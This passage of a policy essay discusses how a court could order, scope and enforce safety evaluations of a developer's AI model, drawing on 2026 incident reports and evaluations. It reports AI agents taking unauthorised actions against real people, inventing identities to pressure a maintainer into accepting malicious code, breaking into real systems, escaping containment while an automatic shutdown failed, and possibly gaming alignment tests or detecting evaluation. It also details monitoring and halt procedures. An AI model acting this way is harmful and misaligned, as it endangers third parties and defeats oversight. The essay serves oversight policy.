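It is hard to define which updates should require a new evaluation. Larch may adjust a model every week, and testing each change would take up most of its testers' time. If the order covered only new models, Larch could avoid testing an updated model by keeping the old name. The judge could instead list measurable changes that require an evaluation, such as further training above a set amount of computation, new access to the internet, or the removal of a safeguard.

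METR favours assessments on a regular schedule over assessments triggered by any of these events. Its June progress report, METR (2026), describes periodic assessment of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment risks than testing one model when it goes public. METR had just piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and describes the pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A periodic review can cover models that no outsider has heard of, but, like the twice-yearly audits in the draft federal bill, it leaves a gap between reviews.

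A sensible order for Larch would require a written containment plan before training continues, and tests before internal use and again before release. The judge could impose all of these requirements only if the statute covered training, internal use and release.

### The risks to test

The order would have to name the risks to be tested. Otherwise, Larch could test its model only for minor problems, such as rude answers, and report that it found none. The judge could take the list of risks from the statute, from Larch's own published safety framework, or from the risks that the claimants proved Larch had ignored. An order limited to those proven risks would be easiest to defend on appeal, but it would miss dangers that nobody thought to raise in court.

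Tests of hacking ability give the clearest results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports a result that a judge can understand without being a computer scientist: both models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

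Testing whether a model would act against its developer's wishes is much harder. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for checking whether models sabotage safety research. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the tests. She also thinks the science does not yet support talk of outside groups "auditing" the companies. The judge could still order such tests, but should not let Larch treat a good score as proof of safety.

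### Why AI test results are harder to rely on than a DPIA

A ministry writing a data protection impact assessment describes a database that its own engineers designed, but an AI developer has to test its model to find out what it can do, and the results depend on how hard the testers try.

In AISI's July 2026 cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If AISI had stopped after five runs, it would have had roughly a 31 percent chance, or (34/43)^5, of seeing no such actions. That calculation treats the runs as independent, which is not quite right, because one agent left accounts on the internet that later agents found and used. Still, a developer that wants a reassuring report can make one more likely by running fewer tests.

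The test conditions matter as much as the number of runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours 18 minutes for an estimated $50 of computing. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In a lawsuit, the claimants would cite the 12 successes and the developer would cite the lack of a security team. Both would have a point, because the test measured what the model can do without the safeguards that the public version has.

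A model may also detect that it is being tested. When AISI replayed the July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output more often mentioned that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A fingerprint database doesn't have this problem because it works the same way whether or not it is being inspected.

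Awareness does not fully explain the attacks, though. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When the testers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A court should therefore give little weight to a model's answers about how it would behave.

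Test results also go out of date after a model is released. Users can connect the model to new tools, give it more computing power for each task, or find instructions that improve its performance. A test finished in March may badly understate what the same model can do in September.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Once thousands of people have copied them, no court can recall the copies, whereas Kenya's government could at least have told its offices to stop accepting the Huduma card. Published weights also let users undo safeguards. In October AISI reported that filtering protein models' training data for safety worked, but that the effect might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data. If Larch planned to publish its weights, the order should require the testers to try to remove the safeguards before publication.

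### Who runs the tests, and with what access

Larch's own staff know the model best and could start immediately, but they work for a company that wants to launch it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The case relied partly on a staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as negative. Such an error need not be deliberate, but it was someone outside the company who found it.

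The quality of an outside evaluation depends on the evaluator's access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got a great deal of internal data, including interviews with staff and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up rival developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, welcomed the access but backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

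A court could do better here than a voluntary arrangement. Judges regularly make companies show trade secrets to the other side's experts, who are forbidden to share them. A judge could give METR or a similar body full access to Larch's model and records, have the evaluator file an unredacted report under seal, and publish as much of it as possible. The judge would then see the evidence behind the conclusions without exposing Larch's trade secrets to rival developers.

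A government institute is the other candidate. AISI already has the technical staff, and developers let it disable safeguards. But it depends on their cooperation for early access to the next model, so it may not want to testify against one of them in a lawsuit.

### What counts as an adequate evaluation

The least demanding standard would require Larch only to file a report, which is all that Kenya's High Court required of the ministry. The most demanding would set a pass mark, such as a rule that the model must fail every attempt to take over a test network. A pass mark is easy to apply but becomes outdated as models improve. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that by December two models had solved AISI's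 hardest simulation, which AISI had expected to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

Between these extremes, the judge could ask whether Larch's evidence supports its conclusion. METR's May review of Anthropic shows why this differs from asking whether the conclusion is true. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because later evidence, including its own tests, supported this. If it had relied on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A court that looked only at the conclusion would have passed that report, although the evidence in it was inadequate.

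Jurkovic and colleagues reached a similar verdict in October on the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based their own judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A court could rely on such a finding only for a limited time, because one model's limited capabilities are little evidence that its successor is safe. Their review was also "relatively lightweight" and drew only on the internal version of the report, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

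Specialists with more access still found thresholds hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A judge who had heard a few days of testimony could hardly determine whether they had.

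The most practical standard for Larch would therefore cover how the evaluation is done. The order could require tests with safeguards switched on and off, a minimum number of runs, an account of every setup error and discarded run, and a search for signs that the model recognised the test. It could also set an expiry date. A judge can check all of these from documents, much as the judges in the Bridges case asked whether the police had made reasonable enquiries about bias. But unless the statute also forbids unacceptable risk, Larch could follow the method, find something alarming and release the model anyway.

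OpenAI goes further in proposing that safety documentation develop into safety cases, which are structured arguments that state a developer's claims about risk and the evidence for them. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in other industries. A court could still borrow the format, because opponents can challenge a specific claim, such as "the model cannot reach the internet", far more easily than a general assurance.

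### What stops in the meantime

The order has to let testers run the model, because a complete freeze would prevent Larch from complying. But testing can also cause harm, as it did in 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July with several models, leaving internet access on and switching off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, then invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

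AISI had chosen to allow internet access, whereas a misconfiguration had connected Anthropic's models by mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models broke into real systems four times during tests built by one outside partner, after testers had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four incidents. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

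An order that only told Larch to test its model for hacking could therefore lead to a break-in. AISI's own reforms would make good conditions for the order. Under them, an agent gets no internet access unless the testers can justify it, and live monitoring can block the agent while it is acting. AISI's staff noticed the July attack only because general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The judge should also let the testers stop early if they cannot contain the model.

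For everything else, a judge could copy the categories OpenAI used in its own pauses. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could restart, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure systems. An order forbidding Larch to run a model "with tools that can reach the internet" would be much clearer than one forbidding "development".

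OpenAI's rule for alarms is worth copying too. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A judge would need that figure when deciding how much to demand of Larch.

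The September escape showed a gap between that policy and practice. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run instead.

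According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's strongest models also continually test the containment of frontier training. The 35 seconds don't include the time before someone gives the order. In September nearly all the delay came after a person had seen the alert, so a court should want evidence of the whole sequence from alarm to stop. It could order Larch to run surprise drills and file the logs, which an expert could check in an afternoon.

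### Who certifies that Larch can resume

OpenAI itself decided when to restart. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which it has since begun to revise, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The people making these decisions know the system well and can act in hours, but they work for the company that loses money every day the pause continues.

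The judge could keep the decision, but would then have to read a technical report and hear experts disagree about it, possibly several times a year. The outside evaluator could decide faster, but would have a reason to be lenient if it hoped for Larch's next contract. A regulator is more independent, though it would need enough staff to do the work. In the Worldcoin case, Kenya's Data Commissioner took 260 days to confirm that the companies had deleted their data, so the order would also need a deadline.

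The judge must decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If Larch may then resume, an overworked regulator will let dangerous models through by default. If it must wait, the regulator's delay holds up its work. Allowing Larch to resume seems acceptable for internal research under tight containment. But nobody can reverse the publication of weights, so the ban on publishing them should stay until someone lifts it.

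### How far AI could advance during a lawsuit

The Huduma card case took 324 days. AI capabilities can change a great deal in that time, and METR's "time horizons" give a rough measure of how much. METR gives models tasks and records or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of ten hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert ten hours, however long the model takes.

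*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that the time horizon of the leading models on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A 324-day case would therefore last for almost three doublings. If the best models could manage ten-hour tasks when the group sued Larch, at that rate they could manage tasks of about 78 hours, or two working weeks, by the time of the judgment.

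METR's older estimate, from its original data, was that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that slower rate, the horizon in the same case would grow about threefold.

| Length of case | Example | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 days | Irish regulator v X | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 324 days | Huduma card | 8 times | 3 times |
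| 619 days | Katiba Institute's Worldcoin case | 50 times | 7 times |

These figures describe the best models at each date, so the model in the lawsuit would not itself have improved eightfold. It would more likely be obsolete, and Larch would be selling a successor that the claimants had never mentioned. The judge could deal with this by applying the order to any later model that Larch builds before complying.

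The measurements are also uncertain. In a January update, METR (2026) put the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times its central estimate. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

A longer time horizon also does not mean proportionately more danger. In its November work, METR found models weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An eightfold gain in software work is not direct evidence about biological weapons, but it is a good reason to doubt that evidence about hacking filed at the start of a case would still describe the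 risk at the end.

Interim orders can avoid most of the delay. Kenya's High Court, for example, restrained Worldcoin within days of the Commissioner's application. But a judge deciding that quickly would have to rely on existing evaluations, and Larch's offence was failing to do one.

### Faster and better-informed enforcement

The simplest improvement would be for courts to appoint their own experts, which judges in many countries can already do. An expert who answers to the judge could explain why 12 runs are better evidence than three, or say whether Larch's sandbox is really closed. This would do little to speed up the process, because the expert needs time to work and both sides will want to respond. Independent experts are also scarce, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, hold shares in them or depend on them for access.

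A specialist tribunal would build up knowledge from case to case. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, for example, has economists and business people sitting alongside lawyers. An AI version could keep sealed evidence securely and develop consistent rules on adequate testing. But it might have only a handful of cases a year, and its technical members' knowledge would quickly become outdated. Someone who left a laboratory in early 2025 would have worked with far weaker systems than today's. The leading models' time horizon was about an hour then, and now reaches up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks.

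It would be more promising to have a regulator decide first and courts review its decisions, usually deferring to it on technical points. The regulator could inspect Larch's systems without waiting for a lawsuit, employ its own testers and change its requirements when a test became too easy. But it might do nothing, because it lacked money, faced political pressure or was reluctant to upset an important industry. Campaigners would therefore need a right to demand a decision by a fixed date and to challenge a refusal.

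The fourth design would automatically ban Larch from releasing a model until it had filed its evaluation and waited a set period. American merger law similarly requires companies planning a large merger to notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days before completing it. Nobody has to sue to start the pause, and a breach is as easy to prove as a missing report under Kenya's section 31. On METR's estimate, 30 days is about a quarter of one doubling time, which is a tolerable delay.

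An automatic ban encourages companies to file something, even if it is thin. It could also delay an urgent repair to a model already in use, so it would need an exception for security fixes, and Larch's lawyers would test the limits of that exception. The ban would work badly for internal use, which Larch could start without anyone noticing, so inspections and whistleblower protection would be more effective there than a filing deadline.

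### Whether courts should be the main enforcer

The first argument for giving courts the main role is that they are independent. A government may want a powerful model for its own intelligence agencies, or may not want to slow down a national champion, and its regulator will feel that pressure. A judge can rule against both the government and the company. Courts can also force a company to produce evidence and punish it for disobeying. OpenAI's pauses were real, but the company chose when they began and how they would end, and no outsider could have stopped it from changing its mind.

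Court hearings are also useful in a field with so few settled methods, because each side has to state its claims and answer questions about them. An evaluator that negotiates its access with a developer may be reluctant to press the developer on a weak point, whereas the claimants' barrister is hired to do that.

However, courts act only when somebody sues, and people outside a laboratory rarely know what is happening inside it. A judge sees one company and one dispute, usually months late. If the tests in an order become obsolete, the parties have to return to court to change it. Different courts may also set different standards for the same model, as could happen in the state cases against OpenAI. And a judge who makes a technical mistake has no engineers on staff to catch it.

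These objections apply mostly to judging whether an evaluation is good enough, and much less to judging whether Larch filed on time, gave the evaluator the access it promised or ran its model during a ban. A regulator with its own testers should decide whether the evaluation is adequate. Courts should enforce the dates and the access, and make the regulator act if it will not. In a country without such a regulator, giving the decision to a judge with a good expert and power over Larch's computers would still be better than leaving it to Larch.
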